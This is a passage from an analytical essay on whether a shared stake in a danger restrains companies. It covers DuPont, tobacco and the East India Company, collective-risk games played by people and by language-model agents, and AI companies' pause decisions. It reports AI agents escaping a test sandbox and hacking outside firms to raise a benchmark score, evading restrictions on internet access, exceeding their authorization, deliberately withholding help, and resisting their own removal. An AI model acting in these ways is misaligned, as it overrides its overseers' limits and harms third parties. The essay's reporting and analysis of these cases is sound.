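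Of the five cases, the CFC case is the best evidence that shared fate can limit a company. CFCs endangered everyone, including DuPont's directors and their grandchildren, and DuPont announced that it would stop production before any law required a complete halt. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) follows the company's decisions over 15 years, which lets readers compare the danger, the threat of regulation and DuPont's response at each stage.

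| Period | Evidence of danger | Threat of regulation in the US | What DuPont did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1975 | Two chemists publish the theory | Rising, mainly over aerosols | Promised to stop if credible research showed a significant threat; opposed limits |
| 1980 | National Academy of Sciences predicts 16% ozone loss | High | Helped organize an industry alliance against new limits |
| Early 1980s | Predicted loss falls to 2–4% | Low | Stopped funding research on substitutes |
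| 1985–1986 | British scientists discover the Antarctic ozone hole | High | Supported an international limit |
| March 1988 | Scientists measure losses over the northern hemisphere | High, with a treaty signed | Announced a complete phase-out within a week |

Heckert said afterwards that DuPont had simply followed the science. The speed of the 1988 decision supports his account, and another DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that the company had already made the important decision in 1986, when it had considered the finances carefully. By then CFCs were barely profitable. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the skill to make them. Customers would switch to the substitutes only if governments restricted CFCs.

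Maxwell and Briscoe's explanation also fits the events of 1980 better. The predicted danger was large then and would have affected the directors too, but DuPont fought regulation because it had no substitute that customers would pay for. Over the next few years, the predicted danger and the threat of regulation both fell, so it is impossible to tell which decline led the company to drop its research.

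European producers shared the same ozone layer, but many of their customers still used CFCs in aerosols, and they wanted limits loose enough for output to keep growing. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) compares CFCs with methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone. Gareau calls the Montreal Protocol a best case for CFC producers because it offered them new business. Progress on methyl bromide was much slower, and the US government sought exemptions that protected its share of that market. Farmers and manufacturers faced a danger to their own health, but this did not make up for the lack of a profitable replacement.

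Nothing in Maxwell and Briscoe's account suggests that DuPont's executives acted out of fear for their own skin or eyesight. Shared exposure may still have influenced the company indirectly, through the votes and purchases of millions of people outside it. Voters feared the ozone hole because it threatened them too, and their fear made regulation likely. In 1975, consumer pressure had already led Johnson Wax and other large companies to drop CFCs from their sprays, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk.

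The treaty signed in Montreal in 1987 also let companies give up CFCs without losing their customers to rivals, because it put all producers under the same limit. If DuPont had stopped making CFCs by itself, more than three-quarters of the world's capacity would have remained, and rivals could have expanded to take its customers. DuPont supported the treaty on the understanding that it would give European producers no advantage.

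Even then, DuPont was slow to stop making CFCs. Smith (1998) describes it as still making them in rich and poor countries between 1988 and 1995 while it introduced the substitutes. In January 1990 it told Congress that an earlier deadline, July 1996, would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site that collects industry warnings. Maxwell and Briscoe report that a year later DuPont's executives were urging the EPA to speed up the timetable. By then the company had more substitutes to sell and newer measurements of the ozone layer.

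DuPont kept one dangerous chemical, PFOA, and gave up another, CFCs, in the same decade. PFOA was very profitable, and the people it harmed did not know it existed. CFCs made little money, scientists outside the company could measure the damage, and a replacement looked more profitable. These differences explain the decisions better than the directors' exposure does, although two decisions by one company don't prove it.

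### Tobacco

Cigarette makers harm the customers they depend on for revenue. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the medical research for the company and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. The industry publicly disputed that link for decades.

If 10 million people smoke and each smokes for 40 years, the industry needs 250,000 new smokers a year to keep sales steady. That number is the same whether the smokers they replace died of lung cancer, died of something else or quit.

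A 1984 report by Diane Burrows, a researcher at R.J. Reynolds, called younger adults "the only source of replacement smokers" and noted that fewer than 31% of smokers started after the age of 18, according to OxyRomandie's *Key tobacco industry documents related to youth smoking*. In a 1982 memo quoted in SourceWatch's *NBER Models of Price Sensitivity by Age/Sex*, she had warned that losing young adults and teenagers would dry up the supply of new smokers. A company spokeswoman told The Roanoke Times that the 1984 report defined young adults as people aged 18 to 24, but its figures show that most smokers had started by 18.

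A smoker's late death costs the company little. Suppose a 17-year-old takes up smoking and brings the company $365 of profit a year. Smoking kills her at 67, and she would otherwise have lived and smoked until 77. The company loses ten years of profit, but because the loss is 50 years away, it amounts to about $87 on the day she starts, at a discount rate of 7%. Recruiting her is worth about $5,000. The company would therefore pay at most $87 per new smoker to make a cigarette that did not shorten lives, but up to about $5,000 to recruit another smoker.

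The example assumes that a company looks 50 years ahead. Managers who expect to retire in ten years would give her death no weight. A poison that killed smokers within a year would cost the company nearly all of her $5,000 and frighten off her friends, so reliance on customers restrains a company from killing them quickly but not from killing them slowly.

Customers can normally protect themselves by refusing to buy, but nicotine addiction makes that hard. Most smokers also begin too young to weigh the risk well. Taxes, advertising bans, lawsuits and public information have cut smoking heavily in many rich countries, but the industry still sells cigarettes around the world, and tobacco kills more than seven million people a year.

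Some of the tobacco industry's owners died from smoking, as their customers did. R.J. Reynolds Jr., a son of the company's founder, died of emphysema in 1964. His son Patrick sold his shares and began campaigning against smoking in the 1980s. Patrick had a strong personal reason to object, but he no longer had any part in running the company, which launched its Joe Camel advertisements a few years later.

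### The East India Company in Bengal

The East India Company, a London trading firm with a private army, took money from people in Bengal who could not refuse to pay. In 1765, after its army had won control of the region, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the land revenue there. Most of the company's shareholders lived in Britain, and news from Calcutta took about six months to reach them by sea.

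The rains failed in Bengal in 1769, and famine followed in 1770. Estimates of the deaths range from about one million to ten million. The famine put nobody in London at risk of starving. The East India Company's officials in Bengal lived among the victims, but they could afford food, and some were accused of profiting from the rice trade. People who live close to a harm have little personal stake in stopping it if they can pay to avoid it.

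Some officials objected. Richard Becher, the company's representative at the Bengal court, wrote in 1769 that people there had been worse off since the company took over tax collection, but his report changed little. Directors in London could not have stopped the famine once it began, since an order would have arrived half a year too late, but they could have eased tax collection afterwards.

Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported that revenue collections fell from about 15.3 million rupees in 1768–69 to 13.1 million the next year, then rose to 14.0 million in the year of the famine and 15.7 million the year after. He believed that at least a third of the population had died, and wrote that officials had "violently kept up" the revenue. One method was a levy that made survivors pay the rent of neighbours who had died or fled.

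If a third of the people had died, each survivor was paying about 55% more than before, but if the toll was closer to one million in a population of perhaps 30 million, the increase was under 10%. Hastings also had a reason to portray his predecessors' methods as harsh, because he was replacing them. Even on the lower estimate, the company took more money from a smaller and poorer population.

The East India Company depended on Bengal's farmers for revenue, but this protected them poorly because the company's losses from harming them came later than its gains. Collectors met their targets in 1771, while abandoned fields reduced Bengal's output for years. In 1789 Lord Cornwallis, then governor-general, described a third of the company's territory there as jungle. During the famine of 1770, the company bought rice for its soldiers and left the cultivators to starve. Kulveit and colleagues would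 predict this, since the soldiers were the people whose refusal could have ended the company's rule most quickly.

Shareholders received rising dividends throughout, reaching 12.5% a year by 1772. The company then ran short of cash because it had paid for wars and dividends, held a large stock of unsold tea, and found it difficult to borrow during a banking crisis that summer. It had to ask the government for help, and in 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4m, limited dividends until it repaid the loan, and imposed new controls on how it governed Bengal.

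The company had collected revenue from Bengal through a famine, and London had not effectively restrained it. Parliament gained leverage only when the company needed money. Horror at the reports from Bengal helped justify the controls, but the limit on dividends protected the lender, and the settlement did not compensate the survivors.

### Which cases leave records

Four of these five histories come largely from documents that somebody had a reason to preserve or publish. Bilott obtained DuPont's papers through the courts, other lawyers obtained the tobacco companies' papers the same way, and Hastings wrote his figures down because he wanted to change the system. DuPont required recipients of one 1994 memo on PFOA to return their numbered copies for shredding. Most companies in a similar position probably never face a lawyer who persists for nearly 20 years, as Bilott did.

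Surviving records overrepresent harms that came to light and eventually stopped. They leave out companies that did the same damage without being caught, which makes outside restraint look more reliable than it was. They also leave out managers who noticed a danger to their own families and quietly dropped a product before it reached the market, because those decisions left no victims to sue. Such cases would be the best evidence for shared fate.

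| Case | Who inside shared the harm | What decision-makers knew | What stopped or reduced it | Part that stake or reliance played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Everyone, including executives' children | That the additive killed workers; they disputed slower harm | Government rules and catalytic converters | Reliance protected factory workers; stake had no visible effect |
| PFOA | Local staff and their families | By 1984, that a toxic, lasting chemical was in the tap water | Lawsuits and the health study they paid for | DuPont protected staff at work only; the town's need for jobs delayed action |
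| CFCs | Everyone | The theory from 1974; strong evidence by 1988 | A treaty and profitable substitutes | The public's stake worked through votes and purchases |
| Tobacco | Smokers among owners and staff | The link to cancer, from the 1950s | Taxes, lawsuits and advertising bans, only in part | Reliance on new smokers encouraged recruitment |
| East India Company | Almost none of the owners | Officials on the spot reported the distress | Better harvests ended the famine; Parliament imposed controls in 1773 | Soldiers got rice; the company's need for a loan gave Parliament leverage |

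## Experiments in which a group faces a shared loss

In a laboratory, researchers can vary how likely a shared loss is and count how many groups pay to prevent it. They can't run a similar test of whether executives would have acted differently if the danger from leaded petrol had been greater.

### The collective-risk game

Most of this research uses a game that Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues introduced in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Six players receive €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately chooses to put €0, €2 or €4 into a joint account, then sees what the others put in. If the account holds at least €120 after the last round, everyone keeps the money they have left. If it falls short, all six risk losing that money, with a probability they have known from the start.

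An equal share of the target is €20. Suppose the chance of loss is 90% and the other five players pay their shares. If the sixth player also pays, she leaves with €20. If she pays nothing, she has a 10% chance of keeping €40, which is worth €4 on average. At a 50% chance of loss, both choices are worth €20. At 10%, paying nothing is worth €36, so a selfish player would take the gamble.

Ten groups played at each level of risk. Five reached the target when the risk of loss was 90%, one at 50% and none at 10%. People paid more when the loss was likelier, but half the groups failed at 90%, even though paying was clearly in everyone's interest. The five that failed at 90% fell only just short. In a group that stops at €114, each player has given up €19 on average and has a 10% chance of keeping the other €21.

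Mistrust can cause this even when no one is greedy or confused. One player cannot raise €120 alone, so if she thinks the others will stop contributing, she does best to stop too. She is in the same position as the owner in the stake formula whose refusal would remove little of the risk because a rival would go ahead anyway.

### Unequal players and promises

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, ran the game with 240 students and a 50% chance of loss. A computer set everyone's payments for the first three rounds. In half the groups, each player paid €2 a round. In the others, three players paid €4 a round and three paid nothing, which left the "poor" players with €28 and the "rich" with €40. Players in half of the groups could also announce, at two points in the game, how much they planned to pay.

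| Groups that reached the target | No announcements | Announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The unequal groups had a harder problem because an equal split no longer suited everyone. If all six players paid €2 a round from then on, a poor player would finish with €14. If all six stopped paying, she would have a 50% chance of keeping €28, which averages out to the same €14. She therefore had no selfish reason to pay unless the rich paid more than she did. In groups that reached the target, the rich paid an average of €3.17 in the first free round, against €2.06 in groups that failed. Afterwards, 90% of the poor players agreed that the rich should pay more, but only 62% of the rich did.

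The announcements were not binding, but players mostly kept to them. With only ten groups of each kind, the gains are uncertain, since a rise from two successes to six would happen by chance about one time in twelve. A later experiment, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, also found that communication helped. It kept cooperative players contributing when the group had fallen behind, but did not change the behaviour of committed free riders. A company's staff can talk to each other like this, though competition law may stop rival companies from doing the same.

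### When nobody knows where the danger starts

In both of those experiments, the players knew that €120 would make them safe. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested what happens when players know the target only roughly. In groups of ten, each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the target, each player lost €15. In one version the target was exactly 150 chips. In the others, a computer drew the target from a range centred on 150 after everyone had bought their chips.

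Suppose the rest of the group is buying enough chips to be completely safe, and one player considers buying one fewer €1 chip. She would save €0.95, because she would keep the €1 but lose the €0.05 the chip would have paid her. The table compares this saving with her average loss from the extra danger.

| Target | Added chance of disaster | Average cost to her | Groups that made themselves completely safe |
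|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 100% | €15.00 | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | 10% | €1.50 | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | 5% | €0.75 | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | 3.3% | €0.50 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | 1% | €0.15 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed when holding back a chip cost a player less, on average, than the €0.95 it saved. When the target was between 145 and 155, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When it was between 140 and 160, no group avoided the loss, although each chip held back saved one player €0.95 and cost the group of ten €7.50 on average. When the target was certain, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but only 18% did when it could be anywhere from 100 to 200.

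Uncertainty about the size of the loss reduced cooperation much less. In an earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups cooperated whether or not they knew how bad the disaster would be, as long as they knew the threshold that would trigger it.

This matters for harms from companies because managers rarely know the point at which a chemical or a new technology becomes disastrous. But the collapse also depends on how much each player stands to lose. A player has a selfish reason to buy her last chip as long as the range is narrower, in chips, than the loss divided by €0.95. That is about 16 chips for a €15 loss, and it would be 158 for a €150 loss, wider than any range in the experiment. A danger to people's lives might therefore keep a group cooperating despite much greater uncertainty, provided each person's choice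 still made a noticeable difference to the odds of disaster.

Where it would not, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade to enforce its limits on CFCs.

### AI agents that share a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of the same language model share a resource. In one version they are fishermen on a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, each one privately decides how much to catch, then they see what the others caught and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish population dies out.

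The group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, which is 10 tons each. If each member takes 12 tons instead, the lake holds 80 tons in the second month, 40 in the third, and nothing after that. The group catches 160 tons in total, instead of the 600 it could have caught over a year.

Piatti and colleagues ran 15 models through this version and two others, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river. A run succeeded if the resource lasted 12 months. The best model, GPT-4o, succeeded in 53% of its runs. Claude 3 Opus succeeded in 47% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%. Most of the models never succeeded and usually ruined the resource in the first month. When a newcomer told to care only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the success rate fell from 53% to 33%.

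The models failed largely because they did not work out how their catches would affect the lake. When Piatti and colleagues asked each model separately how much it would take, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Groups lasted about four months longer on average when the agents' memory included a sentence to the effect that the stock would shrink if everyone caught more than a given amount. The better models also overused the resource by 22% more when the agents could not talk to each other.

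Those models are now old, but later ones have not simply solved the problem. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on a harder version of the lake. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a month and dropped out for good if it ran out of savings. Some groups could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them.

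When fish were plentiful, 52.5% of groups without laws lasted the year without anyone starving, compared with 75% of groups that could write laws. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. In the harshest version, the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 units a month, enough for four agents. Someone starved in all 40 groups without laws and in 39 of the 40 groups with laws.

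Two changes each raised the number of surviving groups to 11 out of 40. When the models could reason at length before acting, all 11 surviving groups did so by removing members, which left fewer to feed. When the group started with a reserve of 100 units, ten of the 11 kept all five members. A company that cared about its staff would much prefer the second change.

Greater ability does not guarantee cooperation either. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), some stronger models helped their partners less than weaker ones did, even though they were told to help and lost nothing by doing so. The models' private reasoning showed that many of these failures were deliberate. Small rewards for helping fixed the problem in models that understood the task but held back.

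Agents that learned by trial and error did far better on the lake than language models. *Kant-Q* (2026) made all five of these agents follow the same rule, and each caught 120 tons over the year, the most that an equal split allows. Because they always acted alike, no agent could learn to take more than the others. Copies of one AI system could in principle share a rule like this, whereas human employees have to trust each other. The rule protects the lake because the agents' own catch depends on the lake, but it would not protect anyone else living on the shore.

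### AI agents in the collective-risk game

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five current models in the collective-risk game. Six copies of one model played together, with the chance of loss ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. At 0% there is no loss to prevent, so every unit contributed is wasted. The table shows how much each player contributed at 0%, out of 40 units, first with the ordinary instructions and then with neutral wording and a statement that only its own final payoff mattered.

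| Model | Groups reaching the target, all risk levels | Paid at zero risk | Paid at zero risk when told to be selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 37.4 | 36.7 |

Claude and Gemini prevented the disaster far more reliably than the students did. But four of the five models also paid when there was no disaster to prevent, and four paid about the same at 10% risk as at 90%, so the risk of loss does not explain their behaviour. Three models could mostly say which choice was worth more at each level of risk, but this made almost no difference to what they paid. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the models may default to an equal split, though their data show only the choices, not the reasons for them.

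The defaults also failed in odd ways. In Qwen groups, players mostly paid their shares for nine rounds, then almost all of them paid nothing in the tenth. Nearly every group missed a target it would have reached if each player had repeated its ninth-round payment. Grok groups kept paying long after they were safe. Groups made up only of Gemini players never failed, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player failed in 19 of 30 games.

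Huynh and colleagues also simulated agents switching to whichever model earned more. When the whole population was one group of six, the model that paid least relative to its partners did best. At 90% risk, the success rate was 47% under this selection, compared with 76% when the model was picked at random. In populations of 30, selection favoured Gemini, which paid exactly its fair share, at moderate and high risk. A company that chose its AI staff by comparing their earnings within one small team could therefore end up with the staff least likely to prevent a shared loss. The study covers one game and one model from each of five developers, so other models may behave differently.

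### What the players could lose

The students risked about €40 each. Häggström suspects most people would be much more careful with their lives, and no ethical experiment can test this. But in another respect the games are too favourable to shared fate, because everyone who could suffer the loss had a say in preventing it, and nobody outside the group was harmed. A company's owners are usually a small fraction of the people it harms, and they keep the profit.

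The AI agents lost nothing, because the lake and the money were numbers in their instructions. Some still behaved as though they had a stake. In seven of the eight models Rehm tested, agents that had written a law to remove somebody were less likely to vote for it when it turned out to remove them. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own law 85% of the time when another agent was the victim and 3% of the time when it was the victim.

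That apparent stake was easy to change. In a separate test, Rehm found that adding one sentence could shift agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. A few words about payoffs had a similar effect on how much Claude and Gemini paid when the risk was zero. An employer who wanted AI staff to ignore a danger might only need to edit their instructions.

People can also delegate their choices to a machine while still bearing the loss, which is closer to a company with human owners and AI staff. Huynh and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who delegated the collective-risk game to artificial agents succeeded more often. They all faced the same danger and wanted to reach the same target, whereas an owner who could move away from the harm might give the agents a different goal.

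## How leaders and staff of AI companies act on a danger they share

Many people who build advanced AI say they face a shared loss like the one in the laboratory games, but with their own lives at stake instead of €40. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*

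No executive could escape human extinction by moving away, so if a personal stake ever restrains a company, it should restrain AI companies. The best evidence of whether it does is what their leaders and staff have given up because of the danger.

### How likely they think it is

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, publicly agreed the same week and estimated the chance of human extinction. The table compares his estimate with three others. Irving's and Williams's estimates come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and Nanda's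 comes from SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* and a Czech news report.

| Person | Employer | Chance of extinction | Period and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | Above 10% | Within a decade |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None reported |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None reported |
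| Marcus Williams | OpenAI | 70%, as reported | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

Williams's figure assumes that nobody intervenes, so he may think the danger is much smaller if somebody does. Nanda and Irving gave theirs in interviews with Palisade Research, a nonprofit that found interviewees through its own contacts. Palisade acknowledges that safety researchers are overrepresented among the interviewees.

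Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that building AI is not like rolling dice, because the size of the risk depends on how developers and governments behave. That is true, but it can lead a developer who trusts his own choices to believe that most of the danger comes from other people.

The broadest evidence comes from a survey that Katja Grace, whose corporation argument began this dispute, has led four times for AI Impacts. The group published the latest results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote in December 2024 to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people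 it had invited by mistake.

The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 people gave at least 10%. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less.

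These answers are weaker evidence of a personal stake than they seem. People can lose power for good without dying, so a researcher who answered 10% may put her own chance of being killed much lower. The question also has no deadline. Researchers saw an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked instead when machines could fill every occupation, they gave 2098. Most respondents could expect to live to 2042, but few to 2098.

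The low response rate is also a problem. About 760 people gave at least 10%, which is less than 4% of those invited. Nobody knows what the people who didn't respond would have said. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to.

Other critics object to the numbers themselves. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized how an earlier round framed its questions, and Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) argues that no data lie behind such percentages. Both criticisms could be right without affecting the test of shared fate, which depends on what people believe. A more awkward result is that only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main concern in a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, cited by Portfolio. Someone can estimate a 10% chance of disaster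 when asked but seldom think about it otherwise.

### What they have done to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories, including Dario Amodei. The total passed 1,200 the next day. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Signing required little sacrifice, since any slowdown would come later, if at all.

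A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

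OpenAI held back more work over the next two months. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. In September an agent got around the restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them with outside tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do.

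Shelving a finished product is the most expensive act of restraint here, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons to do it. Few businesses would want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI would be held responsible for any damage it did. Those reasons would apply even if OpenAI's leaders and staff were in no danger themselves, just as a carmaker recalls cars with bad brakes whether or not its directors drive them.

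On 12 September, between the August and September pauses, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. He gave two reasons: AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what misaligned agents might do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

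1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because competitors cannot legally make every kind of agreement.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an arrangement with authoritarian ones.

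Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but he did not propose that anyone stop training models. Anthropic committed to the first step, letting evaluators in, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This step may embarrass a company and expose its secrets, but it slows the company only if the evaluators find something and somebody acts on it.

Some employees gave up more than their leaders did. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Jonathan Richard Schwarz left Google DeepMind after seven years and turned down offers from other AI companies. Alex Turner, who left DeepMind in June, said his job had "literally" been to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight.

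Resigning is better evidence that someone believes in the danger than signing a statement, because it means giving up a salary. But it does little to restrain the company unless many people leave at once. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 10% and values her life at $10m, so her expected loss is $1m. If quitting removed the whole danger, she should quit any job worth less than $1m to her. If quitting removed only a thousandth of the danger, it would be worth just $1,000 to her. Nanda stays because he believes his work directly reduces the risk, and says he would leave if he didn't.

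Coxon's resignation may have mattered more for what it made public. Several researchers confirmed his account, including Paul Christiano, who had disputed Critch's story of the production web. Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In the DuPont case, outsiders also had to learn what insiders knew before anything changed, which took decades.

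### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once had a rule for pausing AI training that was meant to hold no matter how strong the pressure to continue. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

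The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. Under it, the company now publishes a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with rules for outside review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a rival.

In a post announcing version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. According to the company's assessment, which Zvi Mowshowitz goes through in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the old policy had led Anthropic to develop stronger safeguards and had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar frameworks. But it had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models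 were, and governments had acted slowly. According to PC Gamer's headline, the main reason for the change was that a pause would be "basically pointless" while everybody else went ahead.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, thinks Anthropic has replaced firm barriers with arguments that it finds reasonable. People also dispute how firm the old barrier was. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one participant conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic had committed to pause even if other companies didn't, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. Another replied that Anthropic employees had explicitly told him more than a dozen times that the company had made this commitment.

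Whatever the employees meant, Anthropic was free to withdraw its promise, and did so when it judged that keeping it would not help. The promise could restrain the company only while its leaders still agreed with it. The rule would have been much harder to drop if an outside body could have enforced it.

### Why they keep building

Anthropic's policy in February and Amodei's essay in September are consistent if the company is willing to slow down with its rivals but not without them. The ten owners are in the same position, since each would go ahead with a project that all ten would gladly ban. Amodei has long argued that not building AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. He wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that China does not overtake the United States during a slowdown.

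Irving told Reuters that companies overstate how much this is a coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic's own speed makes others hurry. If so, *r*, the fraction of the danger that a refusal removes, is larger than Anthropic assumes, because a company that stopped would also relieve the pressure on its rivals. He also reads Amodei as admitting that a company can set an example on safety from second place, which weakens the case for keeping the lead.

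An agreement between two AI companies should be easier to reach and check than one among hundreds of chemical manufacturers. Alberto argues in the newsletter *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the most advanced work and that others will struggle to catch up. But competition law may prevent parts of such an agreement, and President Trump has refused to help. Hendrix (2026) quotes him in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Chinese state media called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back.

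Fear of rivals is a convincing explanation if companies support rules that would bind everyone, and to some extent they do. DuPont supported limits on CFCs once it had a profitable substitute to sell. AI companies have no substitute for their product, so their support for a limit is more impressive. But a company risks little by asking for a limit while the government refuses to impose one.

Hope also gives them a reason to continue. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that was untreatable fifty years ago. Bostrom's argument that mortality is a reason to hurry closely fits Amodei's situation, but Amodei still wants more time. In Bostrom's model about one person in 40 dies each year, so a one-year delay that halved the risk would be worthwhile if the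 risk was above about 5%. Someone who accepted Hubinger's figure and expected a year of safety work to halve the risk would want to wait, even for selfish reasons.

Some owners may care more about money than medicine. Even if stopping would entirely remove a 10% risk of death, a founder with $1bn to gain from continuing would be deterred only if she valued her own life at more than $10bn.

When AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than now, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026 and found that nearly 40% wanted slower progress on the most powerful models and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. The second poll is much smaller and used a different question, so it is weak evidence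 that opinion has changed.

Disbelief in the danger probably explains some of this, since a quarter of the AI Impacts sample saw almost no danger. It explains less about the people in the table, who could believe in the danger without believing that the model they are working on is the dangerous one. Hubinger said the risk from present models is low. If every model looks safe enough and nobody knows which one will be dangerous, the developers resemble Barrett and Dannenberg's players, who stopped contributing when they did not know where the threshold was.

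### Marketing and outside pressure

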